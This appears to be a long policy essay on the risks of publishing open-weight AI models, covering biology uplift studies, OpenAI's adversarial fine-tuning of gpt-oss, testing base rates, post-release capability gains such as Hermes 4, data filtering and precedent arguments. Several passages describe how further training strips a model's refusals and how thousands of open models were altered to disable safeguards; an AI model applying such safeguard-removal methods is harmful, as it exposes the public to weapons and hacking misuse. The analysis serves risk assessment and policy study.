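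The computer-based study found a large effect. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biological tasks, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of what the models could do. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

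This study also has weaknesses. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and participants knew whether they had AI. More importantly, someone who answers questions well may still be unable to make an experiment work.

The two results may both hold because AI supplies knowledge but novices lack practical skill, often called tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work. If so, the skill barrier might protect us for some time. But in a November 2026 reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Some of the novices' failures therefore came from faults in the mid-2025 models, and newer models were more accurate. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock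 and Mak add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and they think biosecurity experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

The laboratory trial is useful evidence about the closed models of mid-2025, and probably about open models of similar ability, but it is much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026. To use such a trial as a release test, a developer would need well over a hundred participants for two months, and by then a competitor might have published a stronger model.

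### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what the model could do if someone deliberately made it more dangerous. Developers of open models had usually tested the version they were about to release. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong version to test, because a determined attacker would modify the model first.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they further trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model, first to comply with harmful requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Removing the refusals was easy, and the refusal rate fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities.

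The modified model scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. Even after training for the task, it did not match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, then one of the best open models. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability, which stayed behind o3's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field.

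This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model. If OpenAI's own researchers, with some of the world's best training tools, couldn't make gpt-oss clearly better than o3, a criminal group probably couldn't either. This result is a good reason to accept the capability claim for gpt-oss, or at least to think it likely.

Still, the study compares gpt-oss mainly with o3, and readers must trust OpenAI's view that o3 was itself below "High". METR, which reviewed the methods, asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Others were less confident about o3, as Greenblatt's 35% estimate shows.

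Wallace and colleagues list reasons their tests may not have brought out the model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. They also gave the rival open models no further training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. If so, gpt-oss's marginal risk was smaller than it appeared, but the open models already in circulation were more capable than their scores showed.

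METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 working days. METR's role was narrow, and it was not asked whether to release the model or what would happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology company, retrained the model heavily and published the result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its public statement to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

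### What a pass is worth

Suppose that a test is good but imperfect. How likely is it that a model that passes is dangerous anyway? The answer depends on three numbers: the share of candidate models over the threshold, *p*; the share of those that the test catches, *c*; and the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, *f*. The chance that a model that passes is over the threshold is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

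The numbers here are invented because no one knows the real values. Suppose 5% of candidate models are over the threshold, and the test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are dangerous, and the test misses ten of them. It also passes 855 of the 950 harmless ones. So 865 models pass, and ten of those, about 1.2%, are dangerous.

Even if a 1.2% risk is tolerable for one release, the total risk grows with each open release. If 20 models pass and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is over the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.0116)²⁰, or about 21%.

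The table adds a stricter version of the test, which catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. It also adds a later period in which 30% of candidates are dangerous. These figures are invented too.

| Candidates over the threshold | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Chance that one passing model is over | Chance that at least one of 20 is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
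| 5% | 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 8.7% | 84% |
| 30% | 95% | 30% | 3.0% | 45% |

The share of tested models that are dangerous matters at least as much as the quality of the test. A test that gives fair protection while most models are weak will give poor protection once many are near the danger threshold. This supports the hard-liners' worry about future releases more than it supports doubts about past ones.

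The example assumes that testing errors are independent, which is unlikely because successive models often share a design and testers reuse the same tests. One blind spot may therefore let several dangerous models through. For the same average error rate, this makes it less likely that any dangerous model gets out, but if one does, others are more likely to get out too. The example also treats any model over the threshold as a disaster, when a model could be slightly over and never hurt anyone.

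Defenders of open release can use the same arithmetic. In the first row, the test flags 135 of 1,000 models, and 95 of the flagged models are harmless. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. On that view, governments shouldn't stop a release just because the developer can't rule out danger. Hard-liners put the burden of proof on the developer because the release is permanent. Testing can reduce uncertainty about a model's danger, but it can't settle the disagreement over who should bear that burden.

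### Can better testing answer the objection?

A developer can widen the safety margin by setting the bar for release well below the level of ability it considers dangerous. This is probably the best answer to weak elicitation, because the margin can allow for ability that testers failed to find. In the invented example, the stricter test cuts the risk over 20 releases from 21% to 7%, but it also wrongly flags 285 harmless models per thousand instead of 95. A margin only helps if the developer knows roughly how much its tests underestimate a model's ability. On one set of questions, gpt-oss went from zero to above expert level, which suggests that the gap can be very large when testers mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

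Outside testers help with a different problem: a company wants its own model to pass. Even AI Frontiers' essay, which opposes most limits, would accept required outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. But outsiders depend on the company for access and time. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5, and the model refused so many tasks in one set that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions from the rest. Outsiders may also use the same tests as everyone else and miss the same things.

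Worst-case testing like OpenAI's directly addresses modification by attackers, and I would expect any serious case for publishing a strong model to include it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also treats tests of modified models as necessary for judging the real risks of misuse. Such tests are expensive, though, and a small developer may lack the money and expertise to imitate a capable attacker.

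Closed models can also give early warning, because the capability lag leaves some months to study an ability before anyone can download it. Researchers can test the closed model, its developer can see what users try to do with it, and defenders can prepare. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier. This is a strong reply to the fear of a complete surprise, since only an open model that was ahead of every closed one, or that had some unusual skill they lacked, would catch everybody unprepared.

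The warning is less informative about harm. A closed model's safeguards may stop attacks that an open equivalent would allow, so a few months without harm from the closed model don't predict the same for the open one.

Developers have already had an early warning in biology. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give serious help with weapons, and by that July OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. *Open Technical Problems* cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to 12 months. If that holds for biology, open models of similar ability arrived between November 2025 and July 2026. Developers could therefore estimate roughly when to expect such models, but not whether publishing them would be safe, because nobody had settled that question for the closed models either.

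## Can a model that was safe when published become dangerous later?

Tests before release can only measure what a model does with the methods known at the time. After release, people find better ways to train and use the same weights. A model correctly judged safe at release may therefore be dangerous a year later, when nobody can recall the copies.

Nesov (2024) made this argument on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, two months after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI had just announced o1, a model trained to work through problems in long written steps before answering. Nesov accepted that open models like Llama did not seem capable of dangerous thinking. But o1 suggested that further training could make a model of that class much more capable, and few people outside OpenAI knew how to do it. Nesov worried most about the next, larger generation. A company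 might test such a model without o1-style training, find it harmless and publish it. A few months later, outsiders might learn to add the training cheaply and push the model past thresholds it had not reached before.

### Measures that stay fixed

A sharper version of the argument, from 2025, draws a conclusion for policy. If people can draw more and more out of the same weights, ability on release day is a poor measure of what has spread. It would be better to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into the model, and perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

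exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. To predict text well, a model has to learn a great deal, and later methods may put that learning to uses that the published version could not manage.

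Training compute is easy to estimate because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 36 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty separately limits further training of older models, which addresses the problem Nesov described.

Lawmakers are unlikely to adopt perplexity as a measure, and a compute limit would come too late for Llama. Neither measure shows which subjects a model has learned. A model whose developer left virology out of the training text might predict most other text very well and still have learned little about viruses. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. These measures can suggest that a model may have unused ability,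 but they can't show that the ability is dangerous.

### What happened to Llama 3.1 405B

The 2025 argument used Llama as its example. According to the argument, by February 2025 anyone could cheaply turn Llama into a reasoning model with 1,000 worked examples from a project called s1, which had been impossible in July 2024.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed something close to this in *s1*, but with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much smaller model from another company. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google model write out its reasoning for each. They then chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. They could also make the trained model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to end its reasoning.

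The original model solved eight of 30 problems (26.7%) from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Training raised its score to 50.0%, and forcing it to think longer raised that to 56.7%, or 17 problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. These gains are large for so little work, but they don't show that the same 1,000 examples would have helped Llama as much. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up that covered several model sizes, all Qwen.

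Direct evidence about Llama came in August 2025, when the developer Nous Research published Hermes 4, built on Llama 3.1 405B. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes training on about five million examples, 3.5 million of them with written reasoning. The training took 71,616 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Hermes 4 scored 81.9% on the same competition when it reasoned first and 11.4% when it answered directly. The 70-point difference is only a rough guide to what the new training added, because the lower figure is not the original Llama's score.

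The example was therefore right that Llama could become more capable after release, but the cost it implied is unproven. People did turn Llama into a strong reasoning model about 13 months after its release, but they used about 5,000 times as many examples as s1 did. The training still covered only 56 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the amount in Llama's original training. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $290,000, excluding staff and data. Few individuals could pay that, but it is well within the million-dollar budget that OpenAI gave its imagined attacker in the gpt-oss study.

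It would also be hard to write a rule that covers such work. By the same estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Hermes 4 took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, just above the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ for further training. Teknium and colleagues further trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama in the same way with about 2.4 × 10²² operations, well below the limit, and it scored 73.5%.

### How large are the gains?

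*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure improvements of this kind. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the developer would otherwise have needed five times as much training compute.

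Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some methods made the model far more expensive to run. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion at mathematics problems by writing 100 answers to each and having a trained checker pick the best. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers tend to report the tests on which their methods look best. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator improves only at arithmetic.

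More recent work suggests that large gains are still possible without changing the weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write software around a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The strong models could practise on 5% of the questions from four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The best software raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. The method would work equally well on published weights. However, the result may not extend to messier tasks, because much of the gain came from moving the reasoning into ordinary code, and one of the four tests followed rules that code could exploit almost completely.

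Extra software seems to matter less for strong models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) studied models doing machine-learning engineering on their own. Adding hand-built planners, search procedures or teams of workers to a plain coding agent helped little and often made results worse, perhaps because developers now train the same habits into the model. If so, a model published today has less ability left for extra software to unlock than Llama had in 2024. Nesov also expected testers to see more of a model's abilities as new methods became common knowledge.

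GLM-5.3 is the closest example in hacking. Two months after publishing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had trained it further into GLM-5.3, which passed a few of the Anthropic tests on which GLM-5.2 had scored zero. Z.ai used its own staff, data and computers, so this doesn't show that a criminal group could have done the same. But anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its failures in June would have underestimated what a skilled team could soon turn it into. OpenAI achieved little when it tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking in 2025, so such gains vary between models and teams.

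Developers can look for some of this hidden ability in advance. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it can already do from training that gives it new abilities. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A tester who finds one should suspect that later training could make success routine. Repeated testing works better for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked, than for laboratory biology, where checking is slow. It can't detect an ability that the model will gain only from later training.

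### How long do built-in safeguards last?

A published model can also become more dangerous when people remove its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can realistically aim only to make removing them expensive. People have already made versions of thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

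Ordinary improvements to a model can also weaken its safeguards as a side effect. Teknium and colleagues tested how often models complied with requests that leading models usually refuse, except in three especially harmful categories, where they scored refusals as correct. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7. Hermes 4, a version of that model that was much better at mathematics, scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, which means it was much less likely to refuse.

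Developers may get more lasting protection by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological risks in models with about 7 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of biological text, far more than earlier protections had withstood. But the Hermes 4 team trained on nearly 190 times as many tokens, so a well-funded attacker could train on far more text than that experiment tested.

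*Open Technical Problems* reports that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Removing a whole scientific field appears to give more durable protection than removing a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less text, need stricter filtering, or whether they can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filtering may be a poor safeguard against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

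Even good filtering protects less over time, as computing gets cheaper and newer models help with the engineering. If restoring the missing knowledge cost $10,000 at release and the cost halved every year, it would be $1,250 after three years. Filtering can give others time to prepare, but a developer who relies on it should say how long the protection is likely to last.

### Why an old model may stay harmless

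Large models need expensive hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3 needs 5.6 terabytes, far more than a home computer has. This keeps casual users from running such models privately, but a determined group can rent the machines. Smaller models are also improving. Import AI (2025) describes research at Stanford University and the company Together AI that tracks how much open models can do on people's own computers. Hardware requirements also hinder some attacks more than others. A long hacking campaign may need many copies of a model running for days, while someone who wants advice on a weapon may need only a few conversations.

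Newer models also overtake old ones. By the time Hermes 4 appeared, an updated version of DeepSeek R1 was already public and scored 86.5% on the competition problems, so the improved Llama added little to what people could already download. This will often be true, because the cheapest way to improve an old model is to train it on the outputs of a better one, and if the better model is also open, an attacker can use it directly.

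This reply is much weaker if open releases stop. If governments or companies agreed to publish nothing above a certain level, the best models anyone could download would be older ones, and closed models could still produce the examples to improve them. The public models would keep gaining abilities even though the agreement stopped new weights from spreading. This is probably the strongest form of the hard-liners' point, since it concerns the kind of limit they want.

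Defences also improve. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* favours a lag of one or two years between closed and open models, so that the world can prepare. In hacking, the lag is already much shorter. The piece proposes that, if open models catch up, defenders get to use a new model for a period before its weights are released. A waiting period helps only with new models. When somebody finds a better way to use old weights, there is no launch to delay, and defenders may learn of it after attackers do. Still, software flaws that defenders have fixed stay fixed, however much an old model improves.

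Gains in reasoning may also fail to carry over to other skills. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, Hermes 4 scored 25.8% with reasoning and 22.1% without it, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer thinking did not reliably help with questions that depend on knowledge. This is somewhat reassuring about biology, where an attacker needs facts that the model may never have learned, but less so about hacking, which depends heavily on reasoning and code. A model can also look facts up, and Davidson and colleagues found large gains from giving models search tools.

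### How wide a margin would be enough?

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer like the margin that can allow for weak testing, except that this one has to cover methods nobody has found yet. If later methods could multiply a model's effective training compute by *G*, and models become dangerous at compute *T*, the developer should publish only models trained with less than *T*/*G*.

The table shows what this would mean for several values of *G*. The delay is how long leading developers would take to scale from the release limit to the dangerous level, assuming they increase their training compute fourfold each year.

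| Later gain to allow for | Release limit, as a share of the dangerous level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 1.2 years |
| 20 times | 5% | 2.2 years |
| 100 times | 1% | 3.3 years |
| 2,000 times | 0.05% | 5.5 years |

A margin of 20 would cover many of the single improvements in the 2023 review. Improvements of 5 and 20 would together produce the gain of 100 if they simply multiplied. Davidson and colleagues doubt that they do, because each added improvement probably helps less than the last, but nobody knew how large combined gains could get. They found an estimate above 2,000 for one combination of methods in mathematics, though they have little confidence in it.

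People can therefore accept the need for a margin and disagree about its size by a factor of hundreds. A wide margin can keep useful models from researchers and businesses for years because of methods that may never appear. It can also be absurdly strict. If a developer set its danger level at 80% on a mathematics test and allowed for a gain of 70 points, like the difference between the two modes of Hermes 4, it would have to withhold any model that scored above 10%. In August 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that was right, even a margin as narrow as the 1.2 years in the table would have ruled out publishing the best open models of that summer.

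A single margin is unlikely to suit every danger. The measured gains justify a wider margin for hacking than for factual knowledge of biology. They also justify a wider one for a model with little training in reasoning than for one whose developer has already used the known methods. Davidson and colleagues point out that the margin can also be smaller for a closed model, because its developer can still step in.

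## Does calling today's releases safe set a precedent?

Suppose a developer leaves a wide margin and publishes a model that later methods never make dangerous. Some hard-liners would still refuse to call the release safe, because they worry about how people will use the admission when a stronger model is ready. Their argument has these premises:

- People who have moved a line once find it easier to move it again.
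- Each time a release passes without disaster, people take it as proof that publishing weights is safe.
- By the time a dangerous model is ready, publication will therefore be normal, and objectors will have to explain why this case is different.

The conclusion is that opponents should contest publication while models are still weak, and that calling a release safe gives ground away.

None of these premises is about what today's models can do, so the argument applies equally to a release that everyone knows is harmless. Evidence for the premises has to come from how officials, developers and the public have behaved so far.

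### How one step makes the next likelier

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, examined such fears in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). Someone who would accept a first step may still oppose it because it might lead other people to take a second, much worse one. Volokh argues that this fear is reasonable only if some mechanism connects the two steps, and he describes several such mechanisms.

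Many people treat legality as a sign that something is acceptable, so the first step can change their attitude to the second. It can also make the second step easier to carry out. If a government registers guns, for example, it will know where to find them if it later decides to confiscate them. People may also tolerate a series of changes that each seem too small to fight, even if they would have resisted the whole change at once. And a movement that wins the first step looks strong, which attracts allies and discourages opponents.

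Volokh was writing about decisions, such as passing a law. Publishing a model is also a decision, but calling the release safe is only a statement, so his mechanisms apply less well to that.

| Mechanism | Effect of a release | Effect of calling the release safe |
|---|---|---|
| Changed attitudes | Publication looks more normal | Others may be persuaded, because the speaker is known to worry about AI |
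| Lower costs | The next model can use existing software, hosting and expertise | Almost none |
| Tolerance of small changes | The next model needs to be only slightly stronger than one already public | Small, unless opponents repeat the statement for each stronger model and never name a limit |
| Political momentum | Supporters of open release have another success | Opponents may seem to be retreating |

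In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's open Qwen family. The next Qwen model will have users and tools from the day it is released, whatever opponents have said about the earlier ones.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring companies to get licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release, however small the improvement, would therefore have raised the level at which controls on closed models began.

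Calling today's releases safe would probably have most of its effect by changing people's attitudes, since an admission from a worried critic is more persuasive than praise from a supporter. But the effect depends on the reason the critic gives, just as a court ruling applies to a new case only if its reasoning does. Suppose an opponent had said that GLM-5.2 was safe to publish because it had never managed to take full control of a program in tests. The opponent could then have used that reason to object to GLM-5.3, which did take full control. Saying only that "open releases have been fine" would have provided no grounds for that objection.

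People who quote a concession may leave out the reason for it or, as with the NTIA's 2024 advice, forget how old it is. But MIRI's 2024 concession didn't stop it from publishing its draft treaty the next year. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Amodei praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic criticised the release of GLM-5.3 two months later, its critics mainly attacked its commercial motives and its account of Z.ai's precautions. These are only two cases, but in neither does the earlier concession seem to have done much harm.

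Defenders of open release might also make a slippery-slope argument, rejecting even a modest testing requirement because they fear it will lead to a ban. Volokh points out that such fears can block a compromise most people would prefer, and that a firm limit on later steps can make the compromise possible. For instance, gun owners might accept registration if a constitutional right ruled out confiscation.

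### Is "none" easier to defend than a number?

The work of the economist Thomas Schelling offers the hard line a different kind of support. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he asked how countries at war respect limits they have never negotiated. They need a limit that each side recognises and expects the other to recognise. "No gas" was such a limit in the Second World War, when the main powers in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

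The rule "no open frontier weights" has the same advantage over a limit set by a test score. If the limit is 60% on a virology test, a developer whose model scores 61% will ask what difference one point makes, and nobody will have a good answer.

Developers set a precedent for open releases long ago. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) traces open weights back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and notes that models were open before anyone thought of closing them for commercial reasons. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of an open letter, goes back further and begins with the open-source software of the 1980s. Supporters of open release can therefore use this history to claim that openness is normal, even if hard-line opponents never call today's releases safe.

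Hard-liners can now propose, at most, an end to further open-weight releases. They also have to define a frontier model, which usually means choosing a number. Even MIRI's draft treaty relies on numerical limits.

Arbitrary numbers can work well when somebody enforces them. Voting ages and speed limits are arbitrary, and drivers rarely avoid a fine by arguing that they were only slightly over the limit. Schelling was interested in countries with no authority above them, so his point applies more to an understanding between the United States and China than to a law that one government imposes on its own companies.

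### Developers have changed course in both directions

Uneventful releases don't always lead a developer to keep publishing its models. OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018. It released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it published the largest version that November, but the following year it made GPT-3 available only through its own service. Its next open-weight language model was gpt-oss in August 2025, according to the investor-run site State of AI, and by then OpenAI had stronger closed models to sell.

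Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also became more cautious. In July 2024 he called open source the path forward for AI. A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

Chinese companies have moved both toward and away from open release. Cheung and Wang report that Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who gave more weight to revenue. Alibaba still publishes strong models, and Hedlin counts the newer Qwen3.8 among the capable open ones.

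Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its main model closed in 2024, but its leaders decided to switch to open models after DeepSeek published R1. According to Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, they saw that an open model could make a company famous and still bring in business, and that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's closed service.

Zhipu's decision is evidence that one release can encourage another. But the company was copying a commercial success, and Li's stated reasons included neither R1's safety record nor any remark by an opponent.

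Mowshowitz describes a commercial pattern that fits several of these cases. A company that is behind publishes its models to win users and cut into its rivals' profits, then closes them once it has something worth selling. If he is right, market position explains these decisions better than precedent does. This is only slightly reassuring, because some company is always behind. When the leaders close their models, companies a few months behind still have a reason to publish, even if their models are dangerous by then.

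### China's draft export controls

China is a better test, because its government had allowed a long run of increasingly capable releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. If precedent were decisive, those releases should have made limits hard to propose.

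Chinese scholars were nevertheless discussing limits on open releases by the spring of 2026. In May, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed three tiers of rules. According to Cheung and Wang, developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

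Officials were considering similar ideas. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss their most advanced models. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. The talks did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, the release that most worried Anthropic, at the end of August.

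On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, with public comments open until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before transferring these technologies abroad or licensing them for use there.

According to a ministry spokesperson in Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. But companies that open-source AI technology would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied, and the controls would not cover anything already public. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington security think tank CNAS, took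 the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights, but these terms are milder than that suggests.

Within a week, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the registration covered both releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, without actually doing so.

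The precedent argument is partly right. Openness remains the default within the draft, and because the controls exclude published technology, every release permanently reduces what they can cover. But releases have this effect whether or not opponents call them safe. Years of uneventful releases also didn't stop officials from reconsidering. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links their concern partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a closed American model. The officials seem to have responded to what AI could do, without waiting for an open model to cause a disaster.

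China's reasons for supporting open weights also have little to do with the Western safety debate. Cheung and Wang emphasise that China is short of computing power, which makes outside developers' help valuable, and that it wants to run models offline without depending on a foreign supplier. An American campaigner's concession that today's releases are safe is unlikely to affect either reason.

### Exemptions that have lasted

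In the United States, open weights have stayed unregulated mainly because no law has replaced the January 2025 rule, which the government withdrew in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Officials had justified the rule's exemption for open weights by saying that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh" the risks. That justification was limited to a particular time, but publication is still allowed because the government does not have to act to allow it.

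Still, a government without a licensing law can act quickly when it is alarmed. According to a news report quoted by Mowshowitz, the White House used emergency powers in 2026 to delay the most advanced models. Such powers work much better on American closed models than on weights published in China.

The European Union has a more durable exemption. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, frees developers of open general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's figure, so it was already above that threshold when the Act came into force.

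The Act therefore shows that lawmakers can favour open models without exempting the strongest ones. But hard-liners could point out that its exemption can come to cover more capable models without anyone voting to extend it. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would match one trained with 4 × 10^25 in 2024, slightly more than that Llama model used. The European Commission can correct for this by changing the threshold, or by classing a particular model below it as a systemic risk, but officials have to notice the problem and act.

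### Is the precedent worth a fight?

Ryan Greenblatt rejects the precedent argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*. He discusses open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and he expects their release to do more good than harm despite the deaths. He argues that opposing such releases to set a precedent would mean a big fight over a demand the campaigners may only half believe in. The fight would use up a lot of political capital, because open models are popular, at least in a general way, with several important groups. Even a victory would be of doubtful value and change little. He is not sure that campaigning against open weights is productive at any stage.

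He argues in part that the precedent may be unnecessary, because large companies and governments probably won't want to publish models that can greatly speed up AI research or survive without human help. He admits that they might underestimate a model or have a commercial reason to publish it anyway.

An early campaign lowers the risk by *r* × *d*, where *r* is the chance that someone will publish a dangerous model if there is no campaign, and *d* is the fraction of that chance the campaign removes. With invented values of 40% for *r* and 5% for *d*, the campaign lowers the risk by two percentage points. Greenblatt expects both *r* and *d* to be fairly small. A hard-liner can correctly answer that two points would matter a great deal if the release could kill millions of people, but the same money and political goodwill might achieve more elsewhere, such as in screening orders for synthetic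 DNA.

China's behaviour gives some support to his view that governments will act for their own reasons. But this evidence is inconclusive, because the draft would still license open releases automatically and no open model is known to have reached the abilities he has in mind.

His complaint that opponents make demands they only half believe applies only to some of them. Someone who thinks publishing a model useful for bioweapons would do more harm than good can sincerely campaign against it. The complaint is much stronger against anyone who fights the release of a model they privately consider harmless.

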